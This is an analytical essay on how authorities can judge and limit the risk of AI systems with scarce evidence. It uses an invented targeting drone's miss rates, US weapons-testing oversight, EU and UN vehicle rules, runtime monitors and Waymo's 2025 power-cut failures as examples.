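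Giving simulated encounters less weight than staged ones doesn't solve the problem, because the combined miss rate depends on the weight chosen. The rate is 1.1% if each simulated encounter counts as a hundredth of a staged one, and 0.6% if each counts as a tenth. Whoever chooses the weight can use matched trials as a guide, but not the totals.

Even the real and staged encounters shouldn't be added together. The total would be 3 misses in 260, which would lower the upper limit on the miss rate to about 3%. But if 58 of the 60 real encounters involved clean emblems in daylight, they can't offset misses on muddy emblems.

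### Matching each doubt to a limit on use

The authority can divide the claim into parts instead of calculating one total. For each part, it lists the evidence, the largest remaining doubt and a limit on use that would contain the damage if the doubt proved justified. The table shows this for the invented drone, assuming that mud partly covered the emblem in all three staged misses and that operators watching the video recognised all three vehicles.

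| Part of the claim | Evidence | Largest remaining doubt | Limit that would contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function recognises clean emblems in daylight | No misses in the real record or on the range | The real encounters are few and may have been easy | No flights near hospitals or known medical units |
| It recognises muddy emblems | Three staged misses and a cluster of simulated ones | Nobody knows how common such vehicles are | Operators treat a vehicle as unidentified if mud could hide an emblem |
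| It works at night | Two real encounters, otherwise simulation | The thermal camera may not show a painted emblem | The software withholds the target list after sunset |
| It copes with jamming | Red-team trials on the range | An enemy may jam in ways the team didn't try | A runtime monitor blocks the list when a sensor degrades |
| The operator catches misses | Three out of three on the range | Three vehicles are too few, and nobody was shooting | A minimum viewing time for each vehicle |
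| The tested version is the one in use | The developer's release records | Retraining may have changed it | No update until testers repeat the tests |

The last column takes the most thought. A limit is reliable only if enforcing it doesn't depend on the ability that is in doubt. For example, a clock can enforce the ban on night use even if the function performs badly at night. Where possible, engineers should build limits into the software, because a tired operator may forget a written rule.

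The function might have a weakness in good daylight that no test has revealed, and the authority can't write a rule to exclude conditions that nobody has identified. But it can reduce the number of occasions on which such a weakness could do harm, whatever causes it. Suppose a first deployment would bring 500 encounters with medical vehicles, and keeping the drone away from medical units would cut this to 100. At the 3.8% limit, the expected number of missed ambulances would fall from 19 to about 4.

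### What a human check is worth

At 95% confidence, the authority can't rule out a miss rate of 3.8%, which would mean an average of 19 misses in 500 encounters like those on the range. The best estimate, 1.5%, would mean 7 or 8. If the true rate were 3.8%, the count would reach 25 or more by chance about one time in ten.

An operator who catches 90% of the ambulances the machine misses would leave about 2 of the 19 on the list, but only if the operator's errors are independent of the machine's. If thick mud covers the emblem on 12 of the 19 and operators recognise only half of those, 6 muddy ambulances and about 1 of the others would stay on the list, or about 7 in total instead of 2.

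Testers have even less evidence about the operator than about the drone, because they can collect it only from vehicles that the function misses. The operator caught all three misses in the test, but that result is consistent with a catch rate as low as 37%. At that rate, 12 of 19 missed ambulances would stay on the list.

Testing the operator and the function as one system gives a better answer. If operators checked all 200 staged encounters as they would in service, the combined system let no ambulance through, which supports a limit of 1.5%, or about 7 in 500. The 7 is lower than 12 because it doesn't assume the worst about the function and the operator at the same time.

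Operators may also do worse in service than on the range. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) warn of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation. They are writing about language models that present targets fluently and with exact coordinates, but the bias could also affect an operator of the invented drone, who may not look hard at the next entry after seeing 300 correct ones. Designers can make the operator's judgement more independent of the function's by having the operator classify the vehicle before seeing the function's label, or by giving the operator different information, such as the movement log of a medical unit.

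Human checks also take time and people. Kane and Chaudhry report that in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran, US Central Command used an AI model to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets, or about one every 86 seconds. If each check took five minutes, commanders would need at least four people checking at all times. An authority that relies on human checks should therefore specify how many targets one person may check per hour, and require commanders to slow down when they are short of staff.

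### Refusing, testing further or approving with limits

Rejecting the hypothetical drone wouldn't protect every ambulance, because soldiers would still choose targets some other way. Suppose crews now identify vehicles from ordinary video and wrongly list 2% of the medical ones as targets, or 10 in 500. The drone alone would probably make slightly fewer errors, 7 or 8 in 500, but might make many more, 19. With an operator checking its targets, the drone would do better than the crews even at its upper limit of 7 errors, provided that conditions on the test range resemble those in the war.

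This comparison depends on an accurate figure for the present method. If the 2% came from 4 mistakes in 200 exercises, the true number could be from about 3 to 25 ambulances. People tend to examine a new system closely without checking the old one. The authority should also ask how many soldiers would die because nobody found the enemy vehicles that the drone would have found. That number may be larger than any in the ambulance calculation, and it deserves the same scrutiny because it will usually come from people who want the drone.

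The authority can estimate how long more testing would take. If no ambulance got past both the function and the operator in 299 new encounters, the test would support an upper limit of 1% on the miss rate, or 5 ambulances in 500. At 20 staged encounters a day, this would take 15 days. If the function and operator together have a true miss rate of 0.15%, they have a 64% chance of passing. Testing the original claim would take 2,995 encounters over 150 days.

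The present method wrongly lists one ambulance every 10 days. Delaying the drone by 15 days would therefore mean wrongly listing at most one or two ambulances that it might have saved. If the campaign lasts 100 days, the longer test would not finish before it ended, but using a bad drone without any check could add nine wrongly listed ambulances.

On these figures, the authority should reject the claim of 1 in 1,000, run the two-week test and, if the drone passes, approve it for daylight use with an operator's check. If troops are dying for lack of the drone, the authority could approve it immediately with the same limits and run the test in parallel. Either way, the approval should expire on a fixed date, so that continued use requires a new decision. Users can widen the limits in stages as evidence arrives. The authority should refuse approval when no enforceable limit can contain the risk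 from the largest doubt. For example, if the army needed the drone only at night, a daylight approval would be useless and a night approval would rest almost entirely on simulation.

### Independent testing in the United States

An officer who needs a weapon will probably read ambiguous test results more generously than someone with no stake in it. In the United States, DOT&E is meant to provide an independent judgement, though it doesn't run most tests itself. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains that each military service has its own test organisations, while DOT&E approves the operational test plans of major programmes and monitors how the services carry them out.

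In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and end contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Hegseth projected that this would save $300 million a year. DOT&E had partly recovered to 45 posts by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The land warfare unit then had 5 of the 19 posts it had before the cuts, and the cyber unit had 9 of its 10.

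The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Part of the drop came from programmes that had finished testing, merged or ended, rather than from the staff cuts. Even so, there are now nearly four programmes per civilian post, up from about two, and the office has also lost contractors.

The gap is widest in the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track that lets programmes skip some usual steps. GAO found in June 2026 that DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 active fast-track efforts, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. DOT&E staff told GAO that the services could use the fast track to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. Congress has not written the fast track into DOT&E's mandate, and GAO asked it to consider whether to do so.

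GAO identified a risk that troops will receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not confirm a case. This is limited reassurance, because a programme without independent testers is less likely to discover a shortfall. Staff described gaps in electronic warfare expertise, which they would need to judge a jamming test of a system like the invented drone. DOT&E has also reported that measuring the risks of AI-enabled systems takes expertise in software integration and data analytics, and it plans to study where the recent cuts have left gaps in expertise.

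### The case for speed and the case against it

Hegseth defended the changes at the National War College in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Weapons can't protect anyone until they are delivered, and US weapons often arrive very late. GAO found that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capability, up from 10 years in a similar count in 2019. An AI model approved on that schedule would be obsolete before anyone used it.

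Hegseth applied this reasoning to AI in a strategy issued on 9 January by the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding and set a target of deploying the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

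The board can't waive the operational tests that Congress requires for major programmes. It can waive the department's own policies, and the principles for responsible AI are only policy. The under secretary who runs the board also sets policy for developmental testing. Since August 2025 the same official has overseen the Pentagon's AI office, and so is also responsible for fielding AI faster. This makes the shrinking of DOT&E more serious, because DOT&E doesn't report to the under secretary.

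A military campaign can show that software is useful and that crews can operate it under pressure, but it can't establish an error rate unless someone independently checks what the targets actually were, including those the system wrongly selected or missed. This limit applies to Operation Epic Fury, which the Pentagon's AI chief told Congress in May was proving the power of AI-enabled warfare, adding that the question was now how to scale it up rather than whether it works (Stanley, 2026).

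Kane and Chaudhry criticize the strategy but call the removal of many barriers long overdue. They argue that the Pentagon hasn't built up the staff and facilities to evaluate the systems it now adopts so quickly. They add that haste can be self-defeating, because operators will bypass a system if nobody can tell them how it fails. Similarly, commanders put Patriot launchers on standby in 2003 after the loss of the Tornado.

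In its December 2025 report, GAO disputes that testing causes most of the delay. It says that programmes often begin with unrealistic plans, and testing just reveals the problems later. It recommends involving testers from the beginning, testing in repeated short cycles, using digital copies of the system and asking users for feedback throughout. The policies for the two routes that account for most weapons spending largely omitted these practices. The Pentagon fully accepted 7 of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted 5 and rejected 1.

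Short cycles of this kind, which the X-62A team used, are a better answer to delay than waivers. Waivers make more sense for software that drafts routine documents, because users can see and correct its mistakes. With the hypothetical drone, nobody may discover a mistake until after the strike.

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also to ensure that AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Its definition of robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions, which most developers could not demonstrate with scarce data. Trump gave officials 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, and 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI.

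Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) reads the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum neither names an office responsible for assurance nor directs money to assurance. Their criticism is slightly too harsh, because the memorandum assigns named officials to write the test methods, though these will be of little use without people to apply them. It also calls for an AI test range, but only if Congress provides the money.

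GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, suggests that such people are scarce. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February, but the division that promotes its responsible-AI principles had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). GAO also surveyed officials from 10 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which may reflect careful work. More worryingly, four said their requirements were not aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The Pentagon agreed to clarify who is responsible and to address the staffing shortage, but had done neither by 22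 October.

### How civil regulators accept simulation

Regulators of automated vehicles also have to judge rare dangers before seeing many of them. The European Union's regulation on fully automated vehicles allows manufacturers to use simulation as evidence but prohibits approval based on simulation alone. The approval authority must conduct or witness physical tests of the behaviours the vehicle will need. In one test, a pedestrian dummy crosses the lane at 5 km/h, and in another, a car ahead swerves to reveal a stationary obstacle.

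A manufacturer that uses a simulator has to show that its results are credible. In outline, it must:

- define what the simulator is for, its assumptions and its known limitations;
- document the real data behind it, and show that the data covers the functions it simulates;
- find the inputs that most affect the results, and estimate those with particular care;
- compare simulated with real results, using measures and thresholds set beforehand;
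- calculate how uncertainty in the data and the model carries through to the results, and add a safety margin to match.

The manufacturer must also show that its staff are competent to run the simulator, and must trace every result to the software version that produced it. It records all this in a "simulation handbook". The authority can audit the handbook and run its own physical tests. This process sets the limits within which the manufacturer may use the simulator, much like accreditation for one stated purpose.

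The regulation sets no general figure for how closely simulation must match reality. The manufacturer proposes and justifies a tolerance, so a weak authority could accept a loose one. Under the regulation, the chosen comparisons should also be enough to show that the simulator performs the same way in scenarios they don't cover. Nobody can demonstrate this for conditions with no real data, as the Department of Defense's guidebook acknowledges.

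The EU has combined these demands with restricted approval. Since 2022, it has admitted driverless vehicles for specific uses through a small-series scheme, according to Europalov's *Sikkerhetsforordningen for motorvogner 2019* (2026). An amendment that entered into force on 24 March 2026 removed the limit on vehicle numbers for automated valet parking, as Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) reports. Parking is a sensible place to start because speeds are low and a car can usually stop if its system cannot handle a situation.

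Global rules for driverless vehicles, which a UN forum approved on 24 June 2026, will take effect soon unless too many countries object. Manufacturers must meet strict credibility criteria for virtual tests, undergo audits of their safety management and ensure that their systems drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules rely more on a safety case and monitoring in service than on tests with a fixed pass mark, as the forum's session reports explain (collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

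The UN regulation under which countries will approve vehicles isn't yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, numbered 185, on 30 July, and it becomes binding only if no more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. It could therefore take effect at the end of January 2027, later than UN News suggested when it expected the rules to take effect in about a month. Experts are still working on the details, and in October the GlobalAutoRegs calendar listed a second phase of work on the credibility and testing provisions.

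A weapons authority could adopt most of the EU's demands unchanged, and applying them would quickly expose the weakness in the invented drone's evidence. The simulated miss rate is 0.4%, but the staged trials can't exclude a rate of 3.8%. Covering that difference would require a safety margin of 3.4 percentage points, 34 times the limit in the developer's claim. With that margin, the drone would fail even if it never missed an ambulance in the simulator.

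## Collecting evidence after deployment

An authority that approves the hypothetical drone with limits still has to decide when to relax them. In a staged deployment, users start with a few systems in places where a mistake would do little harm, and the authority lets them expand only as far as the systems' operating record supports.

Suppose the invented drone and its operator have handled 300 encounters without putting an ambulance on the target list. Under a uniform prior, they have a 91% chance (301/331) of handling the next 30 without a miss, but only about a 50% chance (301/601) of handling the next 300 without one. If the authority wants at least a 90% chance of no miss in each stage, it can allow 33 more encounters, then 37, then 41, with each stage about a ninth as long as the record so far. Reaching a total of 2,995 encounters would take 22 stages, and the chance of completing all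 of them without a miss is only 10%. Staging gives the authority 22 chances to stop, though it doesn't make the drone more accurate.

### Confidence bootstrapping

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, work out how fast a system's operation can be expanded. They call the process "confidence bootstrapping" because a little confidence in the system's safety justifies a little operation, and if that operation is safe, it then justifies more confidence.

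The assessor first states a probability that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. This probability must come from evidence gathered before deployment, such as tests and design analysis. As in conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor then assumes the worst case for the remaining probability, which is a fault that causes mishaps rarely enough for the system to have survived so far but often enough to threaten the next period of operation. The result depends only on how long that period is compared with the mishap-free record.

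| Length of next period, compared with the record so far | Starting probability of no fault needed for 90% confidence of no mishap | Needed for 95% | Needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth as long | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| The same length | 67% | 82% | 94% |
| Five times as long | 84% | 92% | 98% |

After 300 trips without a mishap, an assessor who was 50% confident in the system at the start can be 95% confident that the next 60 trips will also be free of mishaps. An assessor who started at 92% can be equally confident about the next 1,500 trips, but had most of that confidence before the first trip.

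Early operation quickly rules out very unsafe systems but takes much longer to rule out moderately unsafe ones, as an example from Strigini (2025) shows. Suppose 90% of new airliner models have an accident no more than once in 10 million flights, but 10% have one every 100 flights. The first passengers on a new model face an accident risk of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the model is a bad one. A bad model would almost certainly have an accident within 1,000 flights, so after 1,000 safe ones the risk drops to about 1.5 in 10 million. But if the bad models had an accident once in 10,000 flights instead, 1,000 safe flights would hardly change the risk.

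Fleet growth shortens the period that a given record can cover. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, five vehicles run for two years without a mishap, and the assessor can be confident about five times as much further operation. The same five vehicles would take ten years to complete that much operation, but if a factory adds ten vehicles a month, the growing fleet will complete it in about ten months. If the factory adds only three a month in the first year, the period covered never falls below about 15 months.

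These results rest on the same assumptions as the failure-free formula, including that the system and the mix of conditions stay the same. Bishop and colleagues consider these assumptions realistic for a truck in a mine, but for cars on public roads only over short periods between upgrades. Their method also reduces confidence to zero after a single mishap, since a mishap proves there is a fault. That is sensible early on, but a large fleet will eventually have an accident even if its accident rate is acceptable.

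The hypothetical drone's function missed three times on the range, so nobody can claim that it has no faults. But the method also allows a weaker starting belief, that the failure rate is too low to matter during the next stage. For a stage of 300 encounters, a rate of 1 in 100,000 would be low enough. There is no evidence that the rate is that low, even with the operator's help, so the authority should keep to the short stages that the uniform prior allows.

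Starting where mistakes do little harm also conflicts with the assumption that conditions stay the same. Safe flights in daylight, far from any hospital, are weak evidence about flights at night or near a field hospital. The authority should therefore decide separately whether to add drones and whether to change the conditions they fly in. It can rely on the existing record when adding drones on the same kind of road, but should start a new record for night flights.

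### Runtime monitors and fallback modes

A runtime monitor can limit the harm from failures that earlier validation did not reveal. In what the Department of Defense calls runtime assurance, a decision module switches moment by moment between the learned model and a less capable but more dependable alternative. The module might check whether the input or output is outside the range seen in training, whether the system has been in this state before, and whether a tiny change in the input would change the output.

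A simple monitor can limit what a complex model does, even if no one understands the model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes an established version of this approach called Simplex. A learned controller runs the system as long as the monitor calculates that the controller's actions will keep the system within safe limits. Otherwise, a verified controller takes over. The verified controller must keep the system safe, but it doesn't have to perform the task as well as the learned one.

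Simplex works best when engineers can define safety in measurable terms, such as speed, height or distance, as with the X-62A's limits. For the hypothetical drone, a monitor could use position data to block targets near a listed hospital, but it would have no comparable rule for recognising an ambulance elsewhere.

Testers also have to check the fallback. The Department of Defense wants them to verify that the monitor detects when the model is unreliable, that the system switches to the alternative in time, and that the alternative performs adequately. If the alternative is a person, testers should also assess that person's attention, fatigue and response time. A fallback may be unsafe when many vehicles use it at once, even if it is safe for a single vehicle.

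False alarms have no typical rate, because designers can usually catch more problems by accepting more false alarms. The Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical-attack detector that may raise too many false alarms to be usable if its developer is rewarded only for catching attacks. False alarms are a worse problem when the events being monitored are rare. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 vehicles have markings unlike any in the invented drone's training data, and a monitor flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It will raise 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, and operators may soon stop paying attention.

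Some monitors have a guaranteed limit on false alarms. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) tested monitors that compare a running system with a probabilistic model of how it should behave. In all 148 test cases where the model was still right, the monitors' false-alarm rate over 300 runs stayed below the chosen limit. The guarantee doesn't cover missed problems, and an engineer first needs a good model of normal behaviour, which is hard to build from 60 encounters.

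Detectors for unfamiliar inputs are especially hard to validate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes detectors that check whether new inputs are similar enough to the training data. To measure how many unfamiliar inputs a detector catches, testers need examples of them, but nobody has thought to collect the ones that matter most. The developer of the hypothetical drone could leave every image of netting out of training and see whether the detector flags it. A good result would show that the detector works for netting, but it might still miss a new kind of paint.

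The detector flags unfamiliar inputs, but the function may handle a strange-looking truck correctly and miss an ordinary ambulance. Testers should therefore measure how many of the function's mistakes the detector catches, as well as how many unfamiliar images it flags. After a confirmed alert, the developer may have to retrain both the model and the detector and then redo the safety case, which can be expensive.

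### What to record

Whoever reviews the invented drone's record later will need more than a count of successes. Salako and Muhammad recommend logging each decision with the software version, the inputs and the conditions. For the drone, a useful record would contain:

| What to record | What it shows later |
|---|---|
| Software version and settings | Whether the encounter counts towards the current version |
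| Raw images and sensor readings, with exact times | Whether another version would have given the right answer |
| Light, weather, distance and dirt | Which operating conditions the encounter covers |
| The function's label, any monitor alarm and the operator's decision | Which of the three made a mistake |
| The vehicle's true identity, and who established it | Whether the result was correct, a miss or a false alarm |

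The last row is the hardest to fill in, because an intervention can prevent the outcome that would have shown whether it was needed. Analysts can see what happens when a car's safety monitor lets it continue, but when the monitor brakes, they have to work out what would have happened otherwise.

Salako and Muhammad describe several ways of doing this. In a large US trial of connected vehicles, equipment recorded video and logged data ten times a second. Analysts later sorted the warnings into valid and false ones and looked for warnings that should have sounded but didn't. Other researchers recorded simulated drives with the safety monitor off, then replayed them with it on. For drives on public roads, researchers have simulated the path the car would have taken and how other drivers might have reacted. Because these reconstructed outcomes depend on the simulation, the log should distinguish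 them from observed ones.

The invented drone has the same problem when its operator takes a vehicle off the list. Nobody attacks the vehicle, and nobody may ever find out what it was. If someone does attack a vehicle, the strike may destroy the evidence of what it was. The users could have an independent team identify a random sample of vehicles, including some that caused no alarm or disagreement, because reviewing only the encounters that someone complained about would leave out every miss that nobody noticed. If the team checked 300 random encounters and found no miss, that would support an upper limit of about 1% on the miss rate.

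A shadow trial avoids the problem because the function runs and records its answers, but nobody acts on them. Crews could fly the invented drone with its list hidden while they chose targets in their usual way. This would be a good first stage because the function's mistakes could not harm anyone, but it would not show how operators behave once they see the list and begin to rely on it.

### What an update does to earlier evidence

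*Certified Control* (2021) points out that the statistical evidence from a self-driving car's accident-free miles becomes invalid as soon as the code changes. IEC 61508, a general safety standard, is similarly strict and accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, consider this too harsh because a small change rarely ruins a system, so the old record remains relevant, although less so.

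Their method adds one more belief, the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one. The assessor should base it on how often similar changes have made similar systems worse, and on the reason for expecting an improvement. If engineers add an independent safety check without changing the rest of the system, the new version should fail only in cases where the old one would also have failed. A retrained system may also fail in cases that the old one handled correctly.

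The table applies one of their formulas to the invented drone. The assessor is 75% sure that each version misses no more than 1 in 10,000 medical vehicles, and 90% sure that the update has not made the function worse. The claim is still that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence.

| Encounters without a miss by the old version | Encounters without a miss that the new version needs |
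|---|---|
| None on record | 2,050 |
| 60 | 2,180 |
| 1,000 | 1,790 |
| 3,000 | 1,600 |
| 10,000 | 2,300 |
| 20,000 | 3,410 |

The old version's record reduces the number of encounters needed by at most about 450. A short record slightly increases the number needed, because some of the assessor's initial confidence may rest on the possibility that the old version was terrible and the new one is good. A few old successes rule that out.

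A very long record also becomes unhelpful. It suggests that the old version was almost perfect, but the assessor still has a 10% doubt about the update, and the stated beliefs don't rule out an update that turned an almost perfect function into a bad one. Salako and colleagues found the same pattern for a self-driving car that moves to a new city. Under three sets of assumptions, the most useful record from the old city was between 460 and 529 million miles without a death, and further miles there reduced confidence. To avoid this, the assessor would need separate evidence that the change couldn't have done serious damage.

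The same question arises when conditions change but the software doesn't. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that had driven safely in winter and now had to drive in summer, when fewer situations were hazardous. In the paper's example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could replace about 120 summer ones. The analysis does not yet cover software updates and changed conditions occurring together, as usually happens in a war.

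If the developer of the hypothetical drone retrains the function every month, each version will be replaced long before it has encountered 1,600 medical vehicles. Users would be better off with a few well-tested releases a year, unless a serious fault needs fixing immediately.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, had far more operational data than any military drone is likely to have, but it was still unprepared for an unusual event. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, and traffic lights went dark across the city. According to Fortune (2025), some of Waymo's cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing and did not cross, while others stopped in the middle.

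Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), says that the company had driven more than 100 million fully autonomous miles. The software already treated a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But cars sometimes requested a confirmation check before crossing, and so many did so at once that a backlog built up. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service and brought the cars back in waves.

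City officials described a more serious situation at a hearing in March 2026. According to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, people had to retrieve Waymo vehicles manually at least 63 times. At least three vehicles hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. SFCTA also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Fortune put Waymo's San Francisco fleet in the hundreds, so SFCTA's figure may count stoppages instead of vehicles.

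The 100 million miles did not cover this event because cars mostly met separate problems at different times. The power cut gave hundreds of cars the same problem at once, and they all depended on the same remote staff. Suppose ten people can each answer 30 requests an hour. They can easily handle 100 an hour, but if 600 arrive every hour, the backlog grows by 300 an hour, and a request that arrives after two hours has to wait another two. A failure rate per mile gives no warning of this because no individual car has become worse at crossing junctions.

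Waymo explained that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. So it had expanded the fleet without adapting a safeguard that suited a smaller one. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the software and remote staff treat each vehicle as independent. Anyone who expands a staged deployment should therefore test shared resources, such as operators and radio links, at the new scale. The users of the invented drone, for example, would have to check that their operators could cope if every drone met a convoy in the same hour.

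Waymo gave its cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. It also revised its emergency plans, gave its hotline staff more training and began sorting problems by urgency. These changes address the cause it identified, but outsiders can't easily judge whether they are enough. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to say how many remote operators it had for each vehicle, how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic or when it would increase its capacity.

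Later incidents arose in different conditions. Waymo vehicles contributed to gridlock on 4 July 2026, and the mayor then asked for state standards covering major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, the state ordered the company off California's freeways after its cars encountered construction zones (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). The next day, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

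*Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the company stopped all service in the city before the next storms, on 23 November. This was a sensible use of operating conditions, because a taxi company can suspend service in a storm, while an ambulance service or an army often can't.

### Events that happen only once

Evidence from use is weakest for an event that happens only once. A lander's first descent to an unvisited moon produces excellent data, but too late to help that lander. With no earlier attempts, a uniform prior over the success rate gives the lander a 50% chance of success, but that figure reflects only the lack of data. Similarly, a missile defence system that has tracked thousands of ordinary flights may provide no data on mass attacks until one occurs.

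An event that is rare in one place may be fairly common across many. If each city has a major power cut about once in 20 years, a company in one city has a 61% chance of seeing none in a decade, but forty cities that share their records will together see about two a year. Airlines and their regulators already pool their records this way. Bishop and colleagues note that aviation has required severe incidents to be reported and analysed for decades, and that accident rates have fallen over that time, although better aircraft and training must also have contributed.

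Shared reports need enough detail for others to recognise the same weakness in their own systems. For example, giving the number of remote staff, the number of requests and the waiting times is more useful than writing "Remote staff were overloaded". Armed forces have a good reason not to publish weaknesses, because an enemy could exploit them. They can still tell the developer about failures at once and share reports with allies who use the same system.

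Exercises can test how people respond to an event without waiting for it to happen. Waymo could simulate a power outage by sending its remote staff recorded requests at ten times the normal rate. San Francisco's supervisors asked the company to work with city agencies on joint emergency plans, using a federal grant. For weapons, Cummings calls for governments to invest in physical test ranges for AI and to develop common international evaluation methods. The hypothetical drone's users could jam several drones at once on such a range and measure how long the operators take to notice.

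People who know a system well tend to imagine problems that it was built to handle, so outsiders should choose some of the test scenarios. The organisers should also keep the timing secret, so that crews can't see a test coming as they could in the Aegis trials.
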